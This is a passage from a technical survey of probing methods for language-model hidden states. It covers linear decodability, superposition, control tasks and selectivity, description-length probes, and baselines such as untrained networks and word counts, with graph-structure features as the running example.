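XOR is an extreme case because a linear probe on the input explains none of its variance. Suppose the input has one bit for each pair of nodes in a graph, equal to 1 if an edge joins them. The number of edges and the degree of each node are sums of these bits, so a linear probe on the input can compute them exactly. Whether three particular nodes form a triangle is the product of three bits. If each edge is independently present with probability one half, a linear probe on the input reaches an R² of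 3/7, or about 0.43, for this product. The same R² from a hidden state would not be evidence that the network had computed whether the nodes form a triangle, so later work compares probes on hidden states with probes on the input.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers often justify linear probes by the linear representation hypothesis. Its weak form is that features are linearly decodable, and its strong form is that they are also directions the model computes with. Lee and colleagues call these two claims formation and use. They found that "weak" and "strong" often refer instead to the claims that some features are linear and that all of them are. The "some" version is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can answer a counterexample by saying it was not one of the features in question. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" appeared in 11 new papers in 2023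 and 447 in 2025.

The direction used to read a feature from a hidden state can differ from the direction used to write it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the vector that a feature adds to the hidden state its representation vector, and the vector that reads the feature its probe vector. Suppose a state contains only two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with representation vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). The state is then $(z_1 + z_2,\; z_2)$. To read $z_1$ alone, a probe has to subtract the second coordinate from the first, so its vector is (1, −1). Adding (1, 0) to the state raises $z_1$ by 1 and leaves $z_2$ unchanged. Adding the probe vector instead raises $z_1$ by 2 and lowers $z_2$ by 1.

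Garg and colleagues proved that the two vectors for a feature can be almost perpendicular even when every feature is readable. The two must nearly coincide, however, if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, reach a related conclusion by considering how the vectors change with the units of measurement. If one coordinate of the hidden state becomes ten times larger, a vector added to the state has to grow tenfold in that coordinate to have the same effect, while a probe's weight on that coordinate has to shrink tenfold. A good probe direction may therefore be the wrong direction for an intervention.

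### Why linear structure should appear

Part of the explanation is simple algebra at the top of the network. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final hidden state $h$ by that token's output vector $u$. For two possible answers,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = h \cdot (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})$$

which is a linear function of $h$. If a model always prefers the right answer when asked whether a graph is connected, connectedness must be linearly decodable from the final hidden state at the point where it answers. The formula guarantees nothing about density, which the model was not asked for, or about earlier layers. According to Lee and colleagues, the main theoretical results in this literature share the restriction to the last layer, although experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. They list this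 mismatch as an open problem.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) extends the argument to the linear maps inside attention. It proves that if a model passes a feature through such a map, the relevant part of the hidden state lies in a subspace that is the same in every context. However, the paper's definition of a feature already requires it to be linearly decodable, so the theorem describes the geometry of features that linear maps can read but doesn't predict which features those will be.

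Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The model got about 95% of unseen problems right, but a linear probe trained to predict the answer from the MLP's input got only about 20% right, compared with about 1% for guessing. In some other training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. Training alone therefore did not guarantee a linear form when the output layer did not require one.

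Other explanations start from the training data. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) assumes that hidden concepts generate the text, and that the model has enough data and capacity to learn the true next-token probabilities. From these assumptions it derives a link between the model's representations and the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from how often words appear together. For two months, this depends only on the time between them, and the paper proves that this symmetry makes word-embedding models arrange the months in a circle. The same theory explains why historical years form a curve and why linear probes can recover the latitudes and longitudes of cities. Its predictions also match the representations in large language models.

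This second explanation is less helpful for structural features. A city's name appears in many texts, but a newly generated graph appears in none, and its node numbers are arbitrary. Word statistics could explain why a model encodes the number 1902 in a convenient way, but not how it would encode the graph's maximum degree.

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) studies grammars whose rules nest phrases up to a fixed depth. It proves that some transformers can parse these grammars and have hidden states in which a linear map with a constant term can separate the different kinds of phrase. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) had already found by probing that trained transformers can represent phrases this way. The proof does not explain how training would produce such representations.

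### How many features fit

A state with $d$ coordinates has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but it can hold more than $d$ features if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. The overlaps cause interference, meaning that a probe for one feature also responds a little to the others.

Garg and colleagues worked out how many coordinates this takes. They assume that the hidden state is a weighted sum of $m$ representation vectors, that at most $k$ features are active at once, and that each active feature has a value between −1 and 1. Every feature has to be readable with an error below $\varepsilon$, for every possible combination of active features. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, they found:

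- With nonlinear decoding, a classical result says that about $k\log(m/k)$ coordinates are enough.
- With linear probes, about $k^2\log m$ are enough, and at least about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ are necessary. The lower bound also requires that $\varepsilon$ not be too small relative to $k^{3/2}/\sqrt{m}$.

The $k^2$ comes from the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. If any two directions overlap by at most $\mu$, the total interference can reach $k\mu$, so $\mu$ must be below $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions overlap by roughly $\sqrt{\log m/d}$, so keeping the overlap below $\varepsilon/k$ requires $d$ to be around $k^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$.

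Interference normally has mixed signs and partly cancels. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, drops the demand that decoding work for every combination. If the directions are random and the set of active features is fixed independently of them, then without noise it is enough that

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

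where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The requirement now grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$.

For example, with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a million features and an allowed error of 0.5, the explicit constants in Garg and colleagues' construction guarantee linear decoding for any 4 active features. Vompa's formula allows 26, with a 1% chance of failure. Both are guarantees, so a real network could do better, but it could also do worse than Vompa's figure if its features do not have random directions.

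Both results assume that few features are active at once, which is reasonable for topics in a text but not for every structured problem. A Sudoku grid has 729 combinations of cell and digit, so a state of 4,096 numbers could give each its own perpendicular direction without superposition. The 100-node graph has 4,950 possible edges, which is too many for perpendicular directions, and 1,902 of them are present, which is far too many active features for these guarantees to help. A model that stores the graph would have to spread it over many tokens or encode it in some other way.

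### Features that are not single directions

Not every feature is a single direction. Lee and colleagues list studies that found days of the week and months arranged in circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers in spirals in three models doing addition. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are linear, universal and separable directions "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well.

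A circular feature can still be linearly decodable, depending on the target. Suppose that a hidden state represents month $n$ as the point $(\cos(2\pi n/12), \sin(2\pi n/12))$. The state always determines the month exactly, but linear probes give very different results:

| Target | Best linear probe |
|---|---|
| The two coordinates of the point | R² of 1 |
| Whether the month is March | Perfect classification |
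| The month's number, 1 to 12 | R² of 0.63 |
| Whether the month's number is odd | R² of 0 |

The probe for the month's number does poorly because December and January are next to each other on the circle but are numbered 12 and 1. Changing the labels can therefore improve a poor result. In work on the board game Othello, researchers had to label each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of by colour. The circle also fits a broader version of the hypothesis. Yao and colleagues point out that it lies in a two-dimensional subspace, so the representation can be linear even though no single direction is enough.

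Other arrangements are harder for linear probes. Lee and colleagues also cite a study of recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric layers. If a feature sets only the length of a vector, and the vector is equally likely to point in any direction, the best linear probe for the feature has an R² of 0. A probe that adds up the squared coordinates would recover the feature perfectly.

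A linear probe can therefore miss information that is present because the feature is nonlinear, the labels don't match how the model encodes it, or too many other features interfere. The model may still use a feature that the probe fails to find. In Saurez and colleagues' experiment, the MLP answered correctly from the same hidden states on which the linear probe mostly failed, and every layer of an ordinary transformer contains an MLP that could do something similar.

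If a linear probe fails despite plenty of data and a thorough search, the result supports only the conclusion that a later layer could not read the feature, as the researcher defined it, with a single linear map at the layers and positions searched. The natural next step is to try a nonlinear probe, but its success is harder to interpret because a flexible probe may memorize its training labels or compute the feature itself.

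## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that predicts a label well may have read it from the hidden states, or it may have learned the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to estimate how well a probe could do by memorization alone. They worked with words, which recur throughout a corpus. A graph or a Sudoku grid usually occurs only once, so their method must be adapted to be informative about structural features.

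### Random labels that each word keeps

Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that recognizes the word "the" in a hidden state can therefore label it a determiner even if the network encodes no grammar. The control task keeps this shortcut and removes everything else that could help:

1. Give each distinct word in the corpus one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, drawing each tag about as often as it occurs in the real data.
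2. Relabel every occurrence of the word with that tag, in the training and test sentences alike, whatever the context.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same hidden states to predict the random tags, and test it on the held-out sentences.

If the control task randomly assigns "run" the adjective tag, "run" counts as an adjective in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. It can still succeed on held-out sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

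Hewitt and Liang also probed for each word's parent in the grammatical tree of its sentence. For the control task, they could not give each word a random position as its parent, because sentences differ in length and that position would not always exist. They instead randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word or to the last word of any sentence it appeared in.

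The hidden states came from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model made of recurrent networks. The bilinear probe in the table scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their coordinates.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
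| Parent in the tree | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parent in the tree | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the MLP beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random tags. Its advantage on the real tags may therefore reflect a greater capacity to memorize. But the linear probe also learned 71.2% of the random tags, so using a linear probe does not rule out memorization.

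Selectivity can be negative even when the hidden states encode the feature, because the control task can be easier than the real one. A word keeps the same random label everywhere, whereas its real label can depend on the sentence.

### Limiting what a probe can memorize

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways to make probes more selective, and narrowing the probe worked best for parts of speech. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6% and its real accuracy by only 0.1 points. Restricting the linear probe to ten directions in the hidden state raised its selectivity to 33.0, with a real accuracy of 97.0%.

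Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also helped with parts of speech, since a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary labels. For trees, however, it greatly reduced accuracy on the real task. A penalty on large weights worked for both parts of speech and trees, but only at certain strengths, which would be hard to guess in advance.

Dropout, which randomly sets some of a probe's inputs or hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular restriction at the time. It lowered the MLP's selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 4.1, although it raised the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7. Researchers normally use such restrictions to close the gap between training and test scores, but a probe can memorize words without widening that gap, because what it memorizes about a word helps just as much on the test sentences.

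In part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe used it to guess the tag. The experiment does not prove this, but it shows that a 0.6-point gap in accuracy is too small to establish which layer represents parts of speech better. Similarly, a probe for maximum degree might score well on an early layer only because the number of nodes is easy to read there.

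### What recurs in a set of problems

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for parts of speech but not for news topics. They reasoned that control tasks assign labels to words and so do not apply when a whole text has one label. The same difficulty arises in probing for graph density, because each graph has a single density.

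Suppose a researcher gives each of 400 graphs a random yes-or-no label and trains a probe on 300 of them. A large enough probe can memorize all 300 labels, but this does not help it predict the other 100, because the labels are unrelated to the graphs. Test accuracy on the random labels will be about 50% for any probe, so selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus about 50 points. Selectivity therefore ranks probes in the same order as accuracy and does not measure their capacity to memorize.

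Studies that shuffle labels across instances find this pattern. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way classification task for 13 language models. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 on the real labels and averaged 0.332 on the shuffled ones, close to the one-third expected from guessing. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) randomly assigned one of four letters to each question in a visual test and kept that assignment fixed. It treats selectivity above 25 points as evidence that the result is not an artifact of the type of probe. But any type of probe should score near chance on this control if no question appears in both the training and test sets, so the selectivity shows only that the real answers were decodable.

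Held-out data reveal this kind of memorization without a control task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that 591 of its probes fitted their training data well, but 426 of these failed on test data. The paper nevertheless presents such failures as the reason for having a control task.

Shuffled labels remain useful for finding leakage. If a dataset contains each graph in three text formats, the researcher can give all three copies the same random label. Control accuracy above chance then means that copies of the same graph are in both the training and test sets. Shuffling labels separately for each text would not reveal this, because the copies would no longer share a label.

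Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, left out control tasks for a related reason. They probed language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, and no word appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. This split prevents a probe from memorizing words, but parts of words can still recur across the sets. One of their probes, which used the hidden state of a word's last token, could learn that words ending in "-ssion" usually contain at least two s's, even if the model had not counted the letters in the whole word.

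It follows, as a matter of reasoning rather than experiment, that a useful control for problem instances should attach its random labels to something that recurs on both sides of the split. There are several candidates:

| What recurs | Random label | Shortcut that the control measures |
|---|---|---|
| Instance size | One for each number of nodes | Recognizing the size and recalling a typical value |
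| Generator | One for each program that produced graphs | Recognizing the family of graphs |
| Node number | One for "node 7" in every graph | Recalling the usual value for that number |
| Position in a reasoning chain | One for the tenth token of every chain | Recognizing how far the chain has progressed |

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) adapted the method similarly in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. For targets that describe how often tokens occur together, they gave random labels to pairs and triples of tokens instead of single words.

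A probe for node degree needs such a control because a node's number can correlate with its degree. Some graph generators add nodes one at a time and link each new node to existing ones. Low-numbered nodes then have longer to gain edges, so they tend to have higher degrees. A probe could predict degree moderately well from the node's number alone, even if the model had not counted edges.

### Two controls for position in a reasoning chain

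Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, faced the same problem with positions. They had two language models write out their reasoning before answering. They then copied each reasoning token's hidden state into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They trained linear probes to predict this outcome from the copied state.

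The outcome is not a structural feature, but it has a similar shortcut. States from early in a chain led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by reading only the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes to measure this:

- The origin control gives every state at a given position the same random label, for example "correct" for the tenth token of every chain. A probe can succeed only by recognizing positions and memorizing their labels.
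- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random. A probe can do no better than predict the success rate of each position.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUC of 0.836 over 25 tasks. The origin control reached 0.615 and the within-position control 0.552, giving selectivities of 0.221 and 0.284. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the selectivities were 0.197 and 0.263.

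The origin control measures how well a probe can read and memorize positions. The within-position control measures how much that ability would help predict the actual labels, so it is the better test of whether position explains the result. Position explained little on average, but the amount varied by task. For multi-step arithmetic, the Llama probe's AUC was 0.879 and the within-position control reached 0.699, so position could account for about half of the improvement over guessing. For the Web of Lies logic puzzles, the figures were 0.917 and 0.620.

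*Refit the Probe* (2026) applied a similar control to small sequence problems, including tracking whether a running total is odd or even and following successive permutations of three objects. It moved whole label sequences from one input to another, which preserves how often each label occurs at each position. On bracket sequences, control accuracy stayed within 0.001 of the 0.242 obtainable from position alone, while probes trained on the real labels reached 1.000, so position cannot explain their accuracy.

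For graphs, shuffling within groups is probably also better when there are few groups. If a dataset comes from two generators, a probe has only two labels to memorize in the fixed-label control. Almost any probe that can tell the generators apart will then score perfectly on the control, so selectivity will be zero or negative even for a probe that predicts the real feature well. Shuffling the real values among graphs from the same generator avoids this, because a probe trained on the shuffled values can learn only each generator's average.

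### Controls for numerical targets

Subtracting the control probe's score from the original probe's score can be misleading for numerical targets. In the earlier mix of sparse and dense graphs, densities had a standard deviation of 0.05 within each family. If the researcher shuffles the densities within each family, a control probe can still reach an R² of 0.94 by distinguishing the two families. Even a perfect probe would have a selectivity of only 0.06.

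Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used a ratio of errors instead:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{probe error}}{\text{control error}}$$

The result is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for a probe no better than the control, and negative for a worse one. In the density example, a control that uses only the family has a mean squared error of 0.0025. A probe with an error of 0.0005 removes 80% of that error, although its R² of 0.988 is only 0.047 higher than the control's.

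Liétard and colleagues predicted the coordinates of 3,527 cities from vectors representing their names, and measured the error in kilometres. Their control shuffled the coordinates among the cities ten times and averaged the errors. With an MLP probe, the error reduction was 0.67 for Word2Vec (an older method that gives each word one fixed vector), 0.59 for the larger version of BERT and 0.42 for GPT-2. Shuffling across all cities shows how much the probe improves on guessing, but not how much it improves on a shortcut such as recognizing the country.

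The ratio also depends on the control's error. When Liétard and colleagues used linear probes to predict the populations of countries, GPT-2's probe had the largest error of the six models, but GPT-2 still had the best error reduction, 0.37, because its control error was unusually large.

A control probe that overfits its random labels can inflate the error reduction. Suppose the target has a variance of 100 and the real probe has a mean squared error of 40. A control that always predicts the mean has an error of 100, so the error reduction is 0.6, the same as R². If the control overfits and its error is 160, the error reduction rises to 0.75, though the real probe has not changed. The inflation is greater under Wang and colleagues' definition of selectivity for numerical targets, which subtracts the control R² from the real R². The control R² in this example is −0.6, so selectivity is 1.2,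 even though R² cannot exceed 1. It is therefore safer to report the control error separately and to choose the control's penalty on validation data.

### What selectivity does not measure

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found that two tests of the same method gave conflicting results. They trained vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself would output the label, instead of training a classifier on hidden states. They compared this method with ordinary probes on parts of speech, a control task with random tags, and a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

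| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

Prompting looks the most prone to memorization when judged by selectivity. But on the untrained network, it barely beat always guessing the most common tag, which is right 12.6% of the time, while the other two methods learned much more. Li and colleagues then ran the control task on the untrained network, and accuracy fell for all three methods, to 7.7% for prompting. They concluded that control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

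Hewitt and Liang had already relied on this dependence when they used one kind of probe to compare two layers. Researchers can use selectivity to compare probes on the same hidden states, or layers with the same kind of probe. Prompting fits neither case, because the added vectors change the hidden states that GPT-2 computes. The test on the untrained network is also inconclusive, because prompting works by steering a model, and Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in a random network may prevent this. If so, prompting's failure on the untrained network does not show how much it can memorize with a trained network.

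Pimentel and colleagues object to selectivity itself. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from training. Choosing a probe for its selectivity therefore means choosing one bad at memorizing. They see no reason to penalize memorization, which is also part of how people learn words. This fits their advice to use the strongest probe available.

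The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang found that their MLP often labelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, and that the linear probe did so less often. They suspected that the MLP was combining separate signs of plurals and names in a way that did not reflect the model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP was more accurate overall, so a stronger probe is less likely to mislead.

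Pimentel and other colleagues took a more moderate position later the same year in *Pareto Probing* (2020). They accepted that maximizing accuracy alone reveals nothing about the hidden states, and argued that a probe should be judged by both its accuracy and its complexity. According to Belinkov's summary, they proposed reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity over a range of probes.

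High selectivity also doesn't rule out the case described earlier, in which a strong probe computes the maximum degree itself. Such a probe would succeed on new graphs and fail on random labels, so it would be highly selective even though the model had not computed the feature. This is a reason to keep probes simple even when their selectivity is high.

### Measuring the effort of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to extract a feature. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels, and measure effort as the fewest bits she needs to send Bob the labels. A good probe shortens the message, because a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send if the probe gives it probability $p$. Bob also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to describe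 it.

In their online code, Bob learns the probe from the labels he has already received. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on these labels, and she uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until she has sent all the labels. With $K$ possible labels and blocks $B_1, B_2, \dots, B_S$, the total length is

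$$L = |B_1|\log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j \in B_i}\log_2\frac{1}{q_i(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, $h_j$ is the hidden state that belongs to label $y_j$, and $q_i$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_i$. For example, suppose Alice has eight yes-or-no labels. The first two cost 2 bits. A probe trained on them gives each of the next two correct labels a probability of 0.8, which costs 0.64 bits in total. After retraining, it gives each of the last four a probability of 0.95, which costs 0.30 bits. The whole message takes 2.9 bits instead of 8. A probe that needed more examples to reach the same final accuracy would produce a longer message.

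Their other method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_{j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_w(y_j \mid h_j)}\Big]$$

Here $q_w$ is the probe with weights $w$, $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The KL term measures how far $\beta$ is from $\alpha$. Training minimizes the whole sum, so it removes units that add more to the KL term than they take off the rest of the sum.

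Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 in the table contains ELMo's word vectors before context is added.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
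| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits. At layer 1, the variational code also left a larger probe for the random tags, with 272 and 260 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 55 and 35 for the real tags. Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov consider the ordering of the real and random tasks by accuracy wrong for eight of ten probe designs at layer 0, and the ordering by description length right for all ten.

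Description length also helps with probes that compute a feature themselves. A probe that has to learn how to find the maximum degree from an edge list will probably need more examples or more weights than one that reads the value directly, so its code will be longer. But a code can also be short because of a shortcut, for example when density is easy to guess from the generator. Such a shortcut may explain why description length favours ELMo's first layer while selectivity favours its second, since a probe that can easily recognize words needs a shorter code to predict their tags.

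The online code would also need adjustment for small collections of problems. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of about 950,000 labels, but 0.1% of 413 graphs is less than one. A larger first block means sending more labels without a probe, which makes it harder to distinguish features that are easy to learn from those that are hard. Their formulas also require a fixed set of classes, so a numerical feature has to be divided into ranges or paired with a probability model for the errors.

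Barez and colleagues recommend reporting control-task baselines, using the simplest adequate probe and considering description length. However, they describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs and don't mention that the labels have to recur. A researcher who applied that description to a set of graphs would get a shuffled-label test, which cannot show whether the probe relied on a graph's size or the generator that produced it.

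## Comparing a probe with simple readings of the input

A probe can pass a control task without showing anything about the model's computation, because the answer may be easy to get from the input. For example, a graph's density can be calculated from its header. Researchers therefore also compare probes with predictions made directly from the input and with probes on untrained networks.

### Untrained networks

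An untrained baseline keeps the model's design but replaces its trained weights with random ones. If a probe does equally well on this network's hidden states, training cannot explain the score. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used random recurrent networks this way. They cite a finding by Conneau and colleagues that untrained networks beat many trained ones on several tasks, including predicting which words a sentence contains. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, passed trained word vectors through random networks, and the resulting sentence vectors were a strong baseline.

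Random networks do well because they transform their input but preserve much of its information. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for concepts in the raw coordinates of language models' hidden states. For Mistral 7B, the detection score was 0.844 with trained weights and 0.679 with random ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The paper attributes the random network's above-chance score to similarities between the input vectors of related tokens, which the random layers preserve.

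The closest case to structural features comes from chemistry, where a molecule is a graph of atoms. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network trained to build drug molecules, using 32,054 molecules. Probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained network for every property. For drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586, and for molecular size and weight the untrained copy scored slightly higher. Yet only the trained network could generate good molecules. The paper concludes that these probes are insensitive to what the network learned.

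A single random network is also a noisy baseline, so it is better to average over several. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, found that two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115.

If a probe does better on a trained network than on an untrained one, that is weak evidence that the trained model computed a structural feature. If training only led the model to encode numbers in a form that a linear probe can read more easily, a probe for graph density would improve even though the model never combined the number of edges with the number of nodes.

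### Word and character counts

A text baseline is a classifier that is trained on the same labels as the probe but takes counts of words or short character sequences as input. A common version, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence about the model only if it beats the strongest such baseline, and reports the difference in percentage points.

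Some studies choose test cases in which wording is a poor guide to the label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) predicted which capabilities a query requires, and included 220 queries with misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified the targeted capability for 79% of these queries, compared with about 62% for three text baselines. The advantage of probes can disappear for particular labels. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) classified passages of model reasoning by the operation they perform. Probes did better overall in all three models, but word counts were slightly better for recognizing passages that break a problem into parts, because such passages use stock phrases.

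A text baseline needs enough training data to be a fair test. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labels and 0.836 with 500.

Word counts are unusually informative for graphs. In the standard format, the number of edge lines containing "7" is the degree of node 7. A linear regression on these counts can predict any node's degree exactly, and the maximum degree is the largest count. But the counts don't show which nodes share an edge. A ring of six nodes and two separate triangles produce the same counts, although only the ring is connected.

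### Conditional probing

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's score can hide what the hidden states contribute. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance. If the baseline recovers only one part and the probe recovers only the other, each has an R² of 0.5 and the difference is 0, even though the two together predict the target perfectly.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving both probes the baseline. One probe receives the baseline $B$ joined to the hidden state $h$, and the other receives $B$ joined to a vector of zeros:

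$$\text{gain} = \text{score}([B; h]) - \text{score}([B; 0])$$

In the example, the gain is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The gain measures only what the hidden state adds, with no deduction for what it lacks.

Hewitt and Liang suspected that easy word recognition helped probes on ELMo's first layer predict parts of speech. Conditional probing can test this by using ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline. With plain subtraction, the first layer provided 0.20 bits of usable information beyond the baseline and the second provided 0.16. With conditional probing, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, which halved the difference between the layers. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, plain subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already available from the word vectors fades, while the rest persists much deeper into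 the network.

The baseline need not come from the model. For density, $B$ could contain the numbers of nodes and edges.

### Removing the effect of prompt length

Another approach is to remove a suspected shortcut from the hidden states before fitting the probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tested whether a probe could predict if a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's first attempt at a programming task would be correct. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and its AUC on 444 tasks was 0.881. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, so the probe might have relied partly on length.

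To remove the linear effect of length, a researcher regresses each coordinate of the hidden state on length and keeps only the residual:

$$\tilde h_{ij} = h_{ij} - (a_j + b_j \ell_i)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is coordinate $j$ for task $i$, $\ell_i$ is the length of the task's prompt, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are coefficients that should be fitted on the training tasks only. After this step the probe's AUC was still 0.842. On the data used to fit the coefficients, any weighted sum of the residuals is uncorrelated with length, so a linear effect of length explains little of the probe's success.

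The linear adjustment can leave nonlinear effects in the hidden state. Suppose equal numbers of graphs have 50, 100 and 150 nodes, and one coordinate of the hidden state equals the square of the number of nodes. After the adjustment, that coordinate is about 833 for the smallest and largest graphs and −1,667 for those with 100 nodes, so a probe could still pick out the 100-node graphs perfectly.

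For structural features, the adjustment can also remove too much. The text of a graph has one line per edge, so its length is nearly proportional to the number of edges. Removing the effect of length would then remove most of the information about edge count, so a density probe could fail even if the model had computed density.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places a probe's score between two reference points. The floor is the best R² obtainable from a stated set of simple properties $O$, and the ceiling is the best obtainable from the full input $S$. For a target $T$,

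$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid S)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

The numerator of the floor is the average variance that remains among instances with the same simple properties. The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

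A poor probe can score below the floor, which makes $U$ negative.

Garg's results for scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, show why the floor and ceiling matter. On one dataset, a probe had an R² of 0.81, with a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.97, so it recovered 57% of the headroom. On another, its R² was only 0.57, but the floor was 0.13 and the ceiling was the same, so it recovered a similar 52%.

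Headroom can vanish in two ways. Suppose the target depends on $O$ and on a hidden quantity $Z$, and the rest of the input, $X$, provides evidence about $Z$. If the target hardly depends on $Z$, the simple properties are almost enough and the floor rises towards the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. If $X$ reveals little about $Z$, even the full input is not much help and the ceiling falls towards the floor, which Garg calls weak identification. Each has its own upper bound on the headroom $\Delta$:

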